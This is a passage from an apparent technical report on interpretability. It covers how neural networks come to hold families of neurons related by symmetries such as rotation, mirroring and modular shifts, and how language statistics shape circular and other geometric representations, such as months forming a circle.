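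However, the equivariant SAE was generally worse than ordinary SAEs at reconstructing the activations with few active latents. The method also assumes that every transformation is a power of one basic transformation. That holds for rotations but not for rotations combined with flips, so Gorton's group of 32 would need at least a second matrix. The rotations also turn the entire image, which moves each shape to another quarter as well as changing its orientation.

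The high score for M is evidence that the networks are equivariant but, as with the running totals, it isn't evidence that they contain neuron families. The method finds families of directions, and someone would still need to check whether any of them line up with neurons. Erdogan and Lucic describe their results as early and say they don't know whether one matrix would work as well in much larger models.

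### Sorting brain cells by what they detect

Neuroscientists face a similar sorting problem in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. Its cells respond to patterns at different places and orientations, and researchers want to know which cells have the same function apart from those differences.

Ecker, Sinz and colleagues (2018), in *A Rotation-Equivariant Convolutional Neural Network Model of Primary Visual Cortex*, recorded 6,005 cells in one mouse while it viewed 5,500 photographs. They trained a network to predict the responses from 16 features, each repeated at eight orientations by design. For each cell, the network learned where in the image the cell responds and how much weight to give each of the 128 oriented features. On new images, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.47 with the recorded responses, compared with 0.42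 for the best ordinary convolutional network.

The higher correlation suggests that the cells share features across orientations. But the built-in copies also leave fewer weights to learn from limited data, which Ecker and colleagues recognise as a separate advantage. The copies themselves aren't evidence that the cells share features, because the model's design forces them, as it does in the InceptionV1-like model with sixteen rotations.

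To group the cells regardless of orientation, Ecker and colleagues added up the squares of each cell's eight weights for each feature and assigned the cell to the feature with the largest sum. In 63% of cells, that feature accounted for more than half of the total of the cell's squared weights across all features. The patterns that best excited the cells in each group looked alike but had different orientations. Many weren't the Gabor patterns found in textbooks, and some had a distinct centre and a crescent-shaped surround. The researchers chose 16 features as a practical compromise, and say they don't claim that there are 16 types of cell.

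Adding up squares loses information about how features are oriented relative to each other. A cell that combines feature 1 at 0 degrees with feature 2 at 0 degrees detects a different pattern from one that combines feature 1 at 0 degrees with feature 2 at 90, but their totals are the same. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues (2020) keep this information in *Rotation-Invariant Clustering of Neuronal Responses in Primary Visual Cortex*. Turishcheva, Burg and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reproducibility of predictive networks for mouse visual cortex* that the method shifts each cell's weights through the eight orientations until the cells' lists of weights are as close to each other as possible, then clusters the cells. This is the same idea as Gorton's shifted blocks, except that it aligns all the cells together instead of finding the best match for each pair.

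The neuroscientists have also tested whether their clusters are reproducible, and the results are a reason for caution in work on artificial networks. Turishcheva and colleagues trained the same kind of model several times from different random starting weights, clustered the cells each time, and counted how often pairs of cells ended up in the same cluster. Agreement was better than chance but fairly low, even after they changed the training to improve it. In *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025) note that earlier studies of this kind had not found well-separated clusters in mouse V1, and that it is still unclear whether the cells form distinct types or a continuum.

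Nellen and colleagues then added a training term that pulls cells into clusters. This made the clusters more consistent between runs and kept the predictions about as accurate. That makes the grouping more useful, but training that rewards clusters will tend to produce them, so consistency alone can't establish that the types are real. Group crosscoder clusters need at least the basic version of this test, which is to train several times and count how often the same features end up together.

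### A set of features or samples from a loop?

If Fel and colleagues are right that the curve features in InceptionV1 are fragments of one continuous loop, how many of them an SAE finds may depend mostly on the SAE.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, tested this by training SAEs of different sizes on points from a circle, a simple loop with no separate features. Each latent learned to respond to a different arc, so an SAE with eight latents split the circle into eight arcs, and one with 24 split it more finely. Adding latents kept reducing the loss slightly until the SAE had dozens of them. An SAE can therefore produce what looks like a complete rotational family of almost any size.

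This could also prevent the SAE from finding other features. Suppose a loop is active in 10% of inputs, and giving it one more latent reduces the loss on those inputs by 0.01, so the average loss falls by 0.001. If that latent instead captured a rare feature, active in 0.1% of inputs, it might reduce the loss on those inputs by 0.9, but the average would fall by only 0.0009. The SAE gets a lower loss by dividing the loop more finely and ignoring the rare feature.

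Michaud and colleagues turn this trade-off into a model, adapted from earlier work by Ari Brill. They assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and that giving n latents to a feature reduces the loss on it in proportion to n^−β. A small β means that each extra latent helps only a little, but that the improvement continues for a long time. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N, the total number of latents. If β is smaller, it grows only as

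N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so an SAE with 100 times as many latents finds only about 25 times as many features. Those values are plausible but uncertain. The researchers measured a β of about 0.05 on artificial spheres with six to eight dimensions. A rough estimate of α from language-model SAEs was 0.5 to 0.7. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold and β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

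However, when the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they would if a curve could be faint or strong, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. For a circle in a plane, that means four latents, one for each end of two perpendicular axes. The SAE represents angles in between by combining two neighbouring latents. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic, and probably the strongest argument that manifolds don't take up huge numbers of latents.

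Four latents on perpendicular axes would still pass the table test as a family under quarter turns, even though no four orientations on the circle are special. A real loop of curve activations may also bend through many more than two dimensions, which would leave room for more latents. The researchers say they don't know how this bending would affect the result.

Their measurements on trained networks don't settle whether SAEs divide loops finely. If an SAE does, neighbouring latents should have almost the same direction. In an SAE with 7,680 latents trained on mixed3b, a meaningful fraction did have a near-identical neighbour. But those latents could also be duplicates, which the training doesn't strongly discourage. SAEs for a language model had far fewer such pairs.

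Testing the latents on drawn curves could help distinguish these possibilities. Duplicates would respond most strongly to the same angle, whereas latents that divide a loop would respond most strongly to slightly different angles, which would move closer together as the SAE grew. If the SAE represented the loop with a few axes instead, adding latents wouldn't add angles, but retraining it from different random weights might change them, since a round loop has no preferred axes. Latents for separate features in the network should keep the same angles in every run and at every SAE size.

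## Why do networks learn families that nobody built in?

The most obvious explanation is that the training data are symmetric. Edges and curves occur at many angles in photographs, so a detector for one angle is about as useful as a detector for another.

Suppose curves appear in four orientations, each of which matters in a quarter of the images. If a detector for one orientation lowers the loss on those images by 0.4, it lowers the average loss by 0.1. A second detector for the same orientation lowers it by almost nothing more, but a detector for a new orientation lowers it by another 0.1. A network with four neurons for curves therefore does best with one per orientation.

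That makes a complete family useful, but it doesn't explain why training produces one. With symmetric data, a network that has only a 0-degree detector does exactly as well as a network that has only a 90-degree detector, and neither has the complete family.

### Why flips outlast rotations

A mirrored photograph usually looks like another ordinary photograph, but an upside-down one doesn't, because gravity keeps most animals, buildings and cars upright. Neurons in early layers receive input from only a small patch of the image, where an edge at any angle is normal. Neurons in later layers respond to whole heads and bodies, which are rarely upside down but face left about as often as right. This fits what Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1, where rotated copies of neurons become less prominent in the middle layers and flipped pairs become common.

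Training practice also encourages networks to learn these families. Bökman and Kahl (2023) note in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* that people who train image classifiers always add horizontally flipped copies of the images. Adding altered copies, called data augmentation, makes the mirror symmetry of the training data nearly exact.

Upright objects are probably not the whole explanation, though. In *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) trained a small convolutional network on three versions of a handwritten digit dataset. The digits were upright in the first version and randomly rotated by a multiple of 90 degrees in the other two. In the third, the network also had to identify the rotation. Rotation equivariance fell with depth in all three, up to the final pooling step, even when all four orientations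 were equally common. Later features may be harder to match with rotated copies.

### What makes a network more equivariant

Bruintjes and colleagues' measure suits neuron families better than the channel-by-channel scores described earlier, because activity can move to another channel without lowering the score. They rotate an image by 90 degrees and take one channel's activation map for the rotated image. They then look for the channel whose map for the original image, once rotated, correlates best with it. A channel that matches itself is invariant.

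In the digit networks, equivariance was much higher than invariance in the early and middle layers, so the networks had mostly learned rotated versions of a feature in different channels rather than symmetrical features in single channels. Rotating the training digits made no significant difference until the late layers, probably because the relevant symmetry for early neurons is that of small parts of the image, and the strokes of upright digits already run in many directions.

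The score doesn't prove that the channels form families. The best of 20 channels will match fairly well by chance, and nothing requires the matches for different angles to be consistent.

Bruintjes and colleagues also tested several other possible causes, mostly using translation:

- **Augmentation.** They trained a 44-layer network on CIFAR-10 and shifted test images by 1 to 16 pixels. Training on random crops, or on a mixture of random alterations called RandAugment, increased equivariance from the middle layers onwards. Horizontal flips had no clear effect on it.
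- **Capacity.** They made a 40-layer network two, four and eight times as wide. The wider versions had less equivariance in their intermediate layers, although the final layers were about equally invariant. Bruintjes and colleagues suggest that equivariant features come from a need to compress.
- **Architecture.** Four convolutional networks had more translation and rotation equivariance in their intermediate layers than a vision transformer and a related network without convolutions. After the final pooling step, the vision transformer had the most rotation equivariance of all six.

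The capacity result is more convincing than it looks, because a wider layer has more channels that could match by chance, which should have raised its score. But in the augmentation and architecture tests, the equivariance scores for translation were the same as the invariance scores. The networks weren't using different channels for different shifts, so these tests provide little evidence about families of separate neurons.

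Equivariance might also persist because it makes networks more accurate. Across the same six models, translation equivariance had some rank correlation with ImageNet accuracy in the early and middle layers, and an almost perfect one in the final layer. Rotation equivariance had little correlation with accuracy before the final pooling step. Six models with different designs can't show that equivariance caused the accuracy, and the correlation was weakest for rotation, the symmetry of the family this report has followed most closely.

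### Do equivariant networks have equivariant layers?

Bökman and Kahl show that a classifier can give the same scores to an image and its mirror image without having equivariant hidden layers. Their simplest example has two inputs and one hidden neuron, which reads only the first input and has an outgoing weight of zero. The output is always zero, so swapping the inputs doesn't change it. But the hidden layer isn't equivariant to the swap, because the neuron has no partner that reads the second input.

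One could delete that neuron without changing anything, so the example is a little artificial. A better one is a network that has to compute |x|, the size of a number without its sign. With a single ReLU neuron, the best it can do is something like ReLU(x), which is right for positive numbers and zero for negative ones. If positive and negative numbers are equally common, this halves the error of a network that always outputs zero. Yet always outputting zero is the only option for a one-neuron network with equivariant layers. With two neurons, the network can compute

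|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

exactly, and changing the sign of x swaps the two activations. So the larger network benefits from a complete family, while the smaller one does better with half of it.

Bökman and Kahl's third example is closer to real images. In it, every picture of some class contains both left-facing and right-facing versions of a shape, as a patch of elephant skin might. A network that detects only the left-facing version will classify the picture and its mirror image the same way, and can use the spare neuron to detect another texture. This might also explain some of the missing neurons in real families, although nobody has tested that.

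ReLU helps explain why equivariance often takes the form of reordering neurons. For a layer to be equivariant, transforming the sums before the ReLU must correspond to transforming the activations after it. Mixing neurons breaks this correspondence. For example, adding the sums 1 and −1 and then applying ReLU gives 0, but applying ReLU first and then adding gives 1. Bökman and Kahl prove that the only invertible matrices that give the same result whether applied before or after ReLU are those that reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. This restriction didn't apply to the running totals in the earlier example because they were never negative, so ReLU had no effect on them.

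### One network and its mirror image

Bökman and Kahl conjecture that most convolutional networks trained on data with mirror symmetry end up close to networks with that symmetry built in. Their argument compares one network with a second that starts from the same random weights, but with every filter flipped, and trains on flipped copies of the same images in the same order. After training, the second network is still the mirror image of the first. Since the flipped weights and images were as likely as the originals, the second network is as typical a result as the first.

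They then use an earlier conjecture by Entezari and colleagues that we can usually average the weights of two trained networks without losing much accuracy if we first reorder one network's neurons to match the other's. If this holds for a network and its mirror image, reordering the channels nearly undoes the flip, so each filter's mirror image must be somewhere in the same layer. This fills in the missing step in the explanation from symmetric data, but it depends on a conjecture, and duplicate filters could make the pairing inconsistent.

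To test the idea, Bökman and Kahl flipped a trained network's filters, reordered its channels to match the original, and averaged the resulting weights with the original ones. The more accuracy drops after averaging, the further the network is from built-in symmetry. They also measured the invariance error, the relative difference between the outputs for an image and its mirror image. An "invariance loss" is an extra training penalty on that difference.

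| Network | Training | Invariance error | Accuracy lost by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 on CIFAR-10 | No flipped images | 0.41 | 5.0% |
| VGG11 on CIFAR-10 | Flipped images | 0.28 | 4.0% |
| VGG11 on CIFAR-10 | Flipped images and invariance loss | 0.06 | 0.2% |
| ResNet50 on ImageNet | Standard older method | 0.23 | 3.8% |
| ResNet50 on ImageNet | Older method and invariance loss | 0.07 | 0.5% |
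| ResNet50 on ImageNet | SimSiam, without labels | 0.17 | 12.1% |
| ResNet50 on ImageNet | DINO, without labels | 0.17 | 16.6% |

For comparison, averaging two separately trained VGG11 networks lowered accuracy by 5.1%. Averaging the network trained without flipped images with its own mirror image lowered it by almost as much, so the natural mirror symmetry of photographs seems to have had a weak effect by itself. ResNet50 supports the conjecture better. Averaging a ResNet50 trained on labelled data with its mirror image lowered accuracy by about 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with 20 for two separately trained networks.

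### A theorem about layers

Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, prove that under certain conditions an equivariant network must have equivariant layers. The proof is easiest to follow for a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x), whose output doesn't change when we rotate the image. If g is the matrix that moves the pixels, then

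f(gx) = W₂σ(W₁gx).

We can read the right-hand side as a second network that receives the original image and has W₁g in place of W₁. Its neurons have rotated templates, but it computes the same function as the first network because f(gx) = f(x).

Now assume that two networks of this kind can compute the same function only if they have the same neurons in a different order. Then the second network's templates are a reordering of the first one's:

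W₁g = P_gW₁

So every rotated template already belongs to some neuron in the layer. Applying σ to both sides, and writing h(x) = σ(W₁x) for the hidden activations, gives

h(gx) = P_g h(x),

which is the definition of a neuron family. The outgoing weights must also match, so that neurons in the same family have the same effect on the output. In a deeper network, the same argument gives the rule W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)) for the weights between hidden layers. Provided the reordering is unique for each transformation, the reorderings also combine in the same way as the rotations.

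The proof makes strong assumptions. The network must be exactly equivariant for every input, not just realistic images. The first and last layers must be able to absorb the transformation into their weights, as W₁ absorbed g. The main assumption is identifiability, which means the network's function determines its weights, apart from known symmetries such as reordering neurons. Neurons that do nothing or duplicate others would violate this assumption, so the theorem allows for removing them first.

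Mathematicians have proved identifiability for networks that use tanh, an S-shaped activation function, and for networks that use some other activation functions. For deep ReLU networks, it is an open problem. One obstacle is that ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, so a pair of neurons can pass a number through the layer unchanged. Because InceptionV1 uses ReLU, the theorem doesn't yet explain its curve detectors. The theorem also doesn't cover skip connections, which transformers use throughout, so it doesn't predict families in language models.

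Even where it applies, the theorem doesn't determine which reordering occurs. For example, if every hidden neuron is invariant, P_g leaves them all in place, and each family has one member.

Shahverdi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with small networks trained on CIFAR-10. With tanh, almost all 64 first-layer filters were symmetrical or had a mirrored partner, sometimes with its sign reversed. The theorem predicts this because reversing the signs of a tanh neuron's incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, many filters instead had negative copies that were not mirrored, especially in a network trained to reproduce its input. Such copies let the layer bypass the activation function. The researchers had added a penalty for breaking mirror symmetry, so these networks show how a layer can implement equivariance but not how often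 equivariance arises without the penalty.

### When the equivariance is only approximate

The proof doesn't automatically extend to real networks, which are never exactly equivariant. Even if the rotated network computes almost the same function as the original, identifiability doesn't guarantee that their weights are almost the same up to reordering the neurons.

A small example adapted from Shahverdi and colleagues shows the problem. One hidden neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and has an outgoing weight of −2. Another computes ReLU(2x₁ + 3x₂) and has an outgoing weight of zero, so we can remove it without affecting the output. Swapping the inputs never changes the output. If we change the second neuron's outgoing weight to 0.001, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) still give nearly equal outputs, −1.998 and −1.997. But the second neuron now affects the output, so we can no longer remove it for having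 no effect, and its activation changes from 2 to 3 under the swap with no partner neuron computing ReLU(3x₁ + 2x₂).

The SimSiam and DINO networks may be a real case of this. Both methods train a network to give similar outputs for altered versions of an image, including flipped ones. They had lower invariance errors than the standard network, but averaging each one with its mirror image reduced accuracy by three to four times as much. The method for matching channels is imperfect, so some of that loss could come from bad matches. Still, a low error at the output is not enough to conclude that the hidden layers contain families.

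### Neurons that learn to add

The clearest evidence on why families form comes from small networks trained on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by p, as on a clock, where p = 12. The symmetry is exact because adding 1 to both numbers always adds 2 to the answer. If the training set contains every pair, this shift only rearranges the examples.

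Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out how small transformers solve this task. As Memana (2026) recounts in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, the networks place the numbers around a circle and combine them using trigonometric identities. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied a simpler network with p = 23 and 512 ReLU neurons in one hidden layer. After training, each neuron's weight for the number j was close to a wave,

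α cos(2πkj/p + φ),

where k is the neuron's frequency, φ its phase and α its strength. Its outgoing weight for the answer j was another wave of the same frequency, with phase 2φ. The neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies. Neurons with the same frequency had phases spread almost evenly around the circle, and strengths varied little.

Five neurons are enough to show how this works. Let p = 5 and k = 1, with the neurons' phases 72 degrees apart. Each neuron adds its weights for the two input numbers and applies ReLU.

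| Phase | Weights for 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Activation for 1 + 2 | Activation for 2 + 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 72° | 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 144° | −0.81, −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 | 0 | 1.31 |
| 216° | −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31, −0.81 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| 288° | 0.31, 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 | 1.31 | 0 |

Adding 1 to both numbers moves every activation up one row, with wrap-around. This is a neuron family, with addition in place of rotation.

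With the doubled phases as outgoing weights, the scores for the answers 0 to 4 are

(−0.65, −0.65, 0.25, 0.81, 0.25) for 1 + 2

(0.81, 0.25, −0.65, −0.65, 0.25) for 2 + 3.

The highest scores are for 3 and 0, which are correct, since 5 leaves no remainder. The second list is the first one moved two places to the right. When both inputs increase by 1, activity moves one step through the family and the answer has to move two steps, so equivariance accounts for the doubled phase.

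The symmetry also means that only three sums need checking, 0 + 0, 0 + 2 and 1 + 2. Every other sum comes from one of these by shifting both numbers or swapping them. These three are correct, so all 25 are.

For larger p, one frequency separates the answers poorly. With p = 23, it adds cos(0°) = 1 to the correct answer's score and cos(15.7°) = 0.96 to its neighbour's. If all 11 frequencies contributed equally, the correct answer would score 11 and every other answer −0.5. The real contributions are unequal and noisy. He and colleagues show that the even spread of phases cancels much of the noise.

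Shifting both numbers never changes a neuron's frequency, so under shifts each frequency has its own family. But multiplying both numbers by 2 also multiplies the answer by 2, and it turns a neuron of frequency 1 into one of frequency 2. If we include multiplication, the families could merge into a larger one. The number of families in a network therefore depends partly on which transformations we consider.

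He et al. also explain how a neuron gets its frequency. Its random starting weights contain some of every frequency, and these compete during training. The frequency that starts strongest and best aligned with the outgoing weights grows fastest and becomes dominant. The phases are spread evenly, probably because the task favours none of them, so the random starting weights scatter the neurons around the circle. If so, a family can form without its neurons influencing one another, as long as there are enough of them to fill the circle.

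Similar patterns have turned up in other networks. In *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), a network with only 18 neurons also sorted them by frequency and spread out their phases. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that, in a generalised form of modular addition, each neuron has one frequency and the frequencies are almost equally common. However, Memana gives a counterexample in which a single neuron trained on modular addition doesn't learn a single frequency, so the pattern depends on the training conditions.

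Modular addition is one case of combining the members of a group, and Chughtai and colleagues (2023) found related features in networks trained on other groups. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) analyses networks that receive several members of any finite group and have to combine them in order. Irreducible representations, which describe the group's members as matrices and can't be split into smaller representations, generalise the frequencies of modular addition. For the six rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle, where order matters, one irreducible representation needs 2 × 2 matrices.

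Marchetti and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer and very small starting weights learns these representations one at a time. The order depends on how strongly each one is present in the vectors that encode the group's members. So even when the task is perfectly symmetric, the way the inputs are encoded affects which features the network learns first. Photographs and text are much less symmetric than an addition table, so these results only suggest what might happen there.

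### When only the average is equivariant

Symmetric data and random starting weights can also produce equivariance without a family in any single network. An ensemble averages the outputs of many networks trained from different random weights. In *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, Gerken and Kessel (2024) prove that this average is exactly equivariant if the networks are infinitely wide, there are infinitely many of them, and the training data include every transformed copy of each example. This holds at every stage of training and for every input, including inputs unlike the training data.

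The proof uses a theory of very wide networks, but Bökman and Kahl's mirror-image argument gives the intuition. For every network in the ensemble, a transformed version is equally likely, so the networks' individual asymmetries cancel in the average.

Finite ensembles come close to equivariance. Gerken and Kessel trained networks to predict the energy of a 5 × 5 grid of magnetic spins, which doesn't change when the grid rotates by 90 degrees. On inputs unlike the training data, the predictions of single networks varied under rotation by 82% of a typical energy, while those of large ensembles of wide networks varied by about 0.8%. They also trained networks on rotated pictures of clothing and tested them on handwritten digits at 16 angles. On average, an ensemble of 100 networks gave the same answer as for the unrotated digit at 15.2 of the 16 angles, while single networks trained the same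 way did so at 12.8.

If an ensemble has four networks, each with one curve detector at a different quarter turn, their average responds equally to all four orientations even though no network contains more than one member of the family. If the same four detectors were in a single layer, they would be a neuron family. A wide layer whose neurons start from independent random weights may therefore collect a family much as an ensemble does, which would fit the spread of phases in the addition networks. Bruintjes and colleagues found less equivariance in wider networks, but they tested translation, for which a convolutional network doesn't need separate neurons, so their result doesn't rule this out.

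## What symmetries does language have, and what do they predict?

Image models seem to learn neuron families partly because photographs contain the same shapes at many angles. In text, the analogous transformations are regular substitutions, such as replacing every month with the next one. Doing this twelve times restores the original text, so the shifts form a group. Other substitutions have different structures.

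| Change to the text | Structure | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Move every month or weekday forward by one | Cyclic, with 12 or 7 members | "31 January" becomes "31 February" |
| Exchange one human or programming language for another | Unordered, so any reassignment of the languages counts | Translating back rarely restores the original wording |
| Swap masculine and feminine, or present and past tense | Two-element | "Her" becomes "him" in some sentences and "his" in others |
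| Add one to a number or a nesting depth | A line with ends, so not a group | Nothing comes before depth zero |

A symmetry's structure determines how activity would move through a complete family of neurons. In a family with one neuron for each month, activity would move around a ring of twelve neurons. Languages have no natural order, so in a family with one neuron for each of five languages, each of the 120 ways to permute the languages should permute the neurons in the same way. This condition is demanding because it treats Spanish as no closer to Portuguese than to Japanese.

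Swapping the present and past tenses can belong to a group, because doing it twice restores the original verb. A family of neurons related by this swap has at most two members, as with mirror images. Putting every verb in the past tense can't belong to a group, because "walks" and "walked" both become "walked" and the original tense is lost.

Numbers and nesting depths form a line. If every depth increases by one, activity moves from each neuron to the next, but the neuron for the greatest depth has no successor. The equation f(gx) = P_g f(x) can therefore hold only away from the ends of the line. The integers form a group under addition, but a network can have only finitely many number neurons.

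All of these substitutions are less exact as symmetries than rotation. An edge in a small patch of a photograph looks just as natural when rotated, but changing "December" to "June" in a sentence about skiing produces something few people would write. Whether language has a given symmetry depends on how people use words, which researchers can measure by counting.

### Why months form a circle

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) counted how often pairs of months appear near each other in Wikipedia. Relative to chance, the count depends mainly on the interval between the two months and hardly at all on which months they are. They show that this regularity determines the shape formed by the months' word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words.

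Methods such as word2vec learn embeddings from co-occurrence alone. Karkada and colleagues summarise the co-occurrence of words i and j as

M(i, j) = (P_ij − P_i P_j) ÷ ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

where P_ij is the probability that the two words appear near each other, and P_i P_j is what that probability would be if words occurred independently. M is 0 for a pair that co-occurs as often as chance predicts and 1 for a pair that co-occurs three times as often. It never exceeds 2.

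Karkada and others had earlier found that word2vec approximately learns the strongest eigenvectors of this matrix. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix only multiplies by a constant, called the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector, scaled to length 1 and then multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue's absolute value, gives one coordinate for every word.

Four seasons are enough to show where the circle comes from. Suppose M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones. In the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, the matrix is

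```
1    0.4  0.1  0.4
0.4  1    0.4  0.1
0.1  0.4  1    0.4
0.4  0.1  0.4  1
```

This is circulant, like the weights between curve detectors, because moving every season forward by one leaves the intervals unchanged. Its eigenvectors and eigenvalues are

| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.9 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 0.9 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0.9 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.3 |

For example, multiplying the first row by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0.9 are a cosine and a sine, each measured at four points in the year. Together they place the seasons on a circle, with spring at (0.67, 0), summer at (0, 0.67), autumn at (−0.67, 0) and winter at (0, −0.67).

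The first eigenvector gives every season the same value, so it doesn't affect the shape. The last eigenvector raises spring and autumn by 0.27 and lowers summer and winter by the same amount, which bends the circle into a saddle. The twelve months form a similar saddle because a twice-yearly wave bends the circle made by the yearly wave.

Every circulant matrix has waves as eigenvectors, and its entries determine only the strength of each wave. For the months of the year, M falls roughly exponentially with the interval between two months. This makes the slowest waves the strongest, so a plot of the two strongest directions shows a circle.

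### From Wikipedia to language models

The theory also covers sequences with two ends, such as historical years. Years co-occur mostly with nearby years, but the first and last years of a range aren't neighbours, so the matrix is no longer circulant. For this case, Karkada and colleagues derive an open curve made of waves that don't fit a whole number of times into the range. Wikipedia embeddings follow this curve except for kinks around the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years that they aren't interchangeable with others.

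To test the theory on a language model, Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters, prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded the residual-stream vector at the last token. The months again formed a circle, and the years formed an open curve. For the 48 contiguous US states, the strongest directions varied slowly across the map, as they would if co-occurrence depended only on distance.

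They compare theory and model mostly through plots, so the agreement is visible but hard to quantify. They report that the theory typically gets the waves' absolute sizes wrong, though it seems to predict their relative sizes. Some directions in Gemma had other causes. The strongest direction for U.S. states separated two-token names, such as New York, from the rest, and they left it out of the comparison.

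Unlike word embeddings, Gemma can also use context to correct a word's position. "May" is usually a verb, which pulls its word embedding off the circle. Without surrounding text, its representation in Gemma also stays off the circle in every layer. When the prompt makes clear that the word is a month, the representation moves towards its proper place over successive layers. Co-occurrence statistics may therefore explain the basic shape, but not everything that the model does with it.

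### Removing the direct evidence

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle comes only from sentences that mention two months. They simulated deleting those sentences from the Wikipedia data by setting every month-month entry of M to zero, the value for independent words. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their similarities closely matched the original co-occurrences.

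This is because words such as "ski", "beach" and "hurricane" are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and months that share seasonal words end up close together. The months still formed a circle when the vocabulary contained only the months and ten strongly seasonal words, but they came out in the wrong order when the other words were the numbers from "one" to "seventeen".

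In the seasons example, suppose we set all sixteen season-season entries to zero and add four words, such as "blossom", "beach", "harvest" and "ski", that co-occur with the seasons and with one another according to the original pattern. The three largest eigenvalues of the new 8 × 8 matrix are 3.07, 1.46 and 1.46. An embedding that uses only those three still places the seasons on a circle, with a radius of 0.45 instead of 0.67.

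The embedding has to follow the pattern that most of the table shares because it uses only the three strongest eigenvectors. All eight, together with the signs of their eigenvalues, would reproduce the deleted entries exactly, as zeros.

This test used word embeddings, so it doesn't establish that a language model trained on edited text would also keep its circle. It does complicate treating a shift of months as a symmetry, because much of the evidence for the circle comes from seasonal words, which don't change when someone replaces "December" with "January". A more faithful shift would also have to change words like "skiing".

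### Attributes, chords and stars

Two-element changes lead to a different shape. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, describe each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and feminine or masculine. They assume that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently, by multiplying it by some factor. Leaving out a coordinate that all the words share, the embeddings then have one axis for each attribute:

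man (−a, −b), woman (−a, b), king (a, −b), queen (a, b)

The sizes a and b depend on how strongly royalty and gender affect co-occurrence. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives (a, b), which is "queen". The matrix of co-occurrence ratios also has a weaker eigenvector for the product of the two attributes, and this eigenvector would spoil the arithmetic. Taking logarithms removes it by turning each ratio from a product of factors into a sum. On a standard set of 19,544 analogies, embeddings made from the logarithms did better than those made from the ratios.

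Korchinski and colleagues also tested these analogies after deleting the co-occurrences of the pairs that define a relation, such as "king" with "queen", and accuracy on Wikipedia data fell only slightly. In their model, the analogies persist because many other words carry information about gender, which is similar to the explanation for the month result. They extend the model to words with a neutral value, which suits English better because most English nouns have no gender.

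Unordered sets also have a simple geometry. If M has one value for every language paired with itself and the same lower value for every pair of different languages, all the embeddings are equally far apart. Three languages form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. Differences in how closely pairs of real languages are associated would distort these shapes.

Storan and colleagues, whose averaging method appeared earlier as a way to score a family, prove a general version. If a group can turn any word in a set into any other without changing M, the embeddings consist of entries from the group's irreducible representations. For cyclic groups, these entries are the waves described above. In a Wikipedia sample of 17 million words, they found that averaging the month table over all twelve shifts kept 87% of its variance (R² = 0.87). The predicted positions matched the real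 embeddings with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled months. The similarity was 0.90 before they filtered out most uses of "may" as a verb.

The chords in Bach's chorales test a group in which order matters, since transposing a chord and then inverting it can give a different result from doing the reverse. Treating the 24 chords as a single cycle gave an R² of only 0.699, compared with the earlier 0.830 for transposition and 0.822 with inversion added, so plausible symmetries don't all score equally well with this method.

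The theory then predicts that major and minor chords lie on two interleaved circles. In the strongest plane, raising a chord by a semitone turns it by 150 degrees. A fifth is seven semitones, so raising a chord by a fifth turns it by 1,050 degrees, 30 degrees short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart are therefore neighbours, and the major chords form the circle of fifths from music theory. The predicted and actual positions in this plane had a cosine similarity of 0.98.

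Storan and colleagues found the same circle in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences. The match was 0.91, compared with 0.29 for relabelled chords. They chose the layer because its two strongest directions fitted the predicted pattern well, which favours a high match.

Stars and constellations provide a way to test the theory on a continuous group, the rotations of a sphere. Other researchers had found that language models represent 188 stars and constellations on a sphere when prompted about which ones are close together in the sky. If the similarity of two objects depends only on the angle between them, the theory predicts spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on a sphere. The three simplest give each object's position, and the more complex ones vary faster across the sky.

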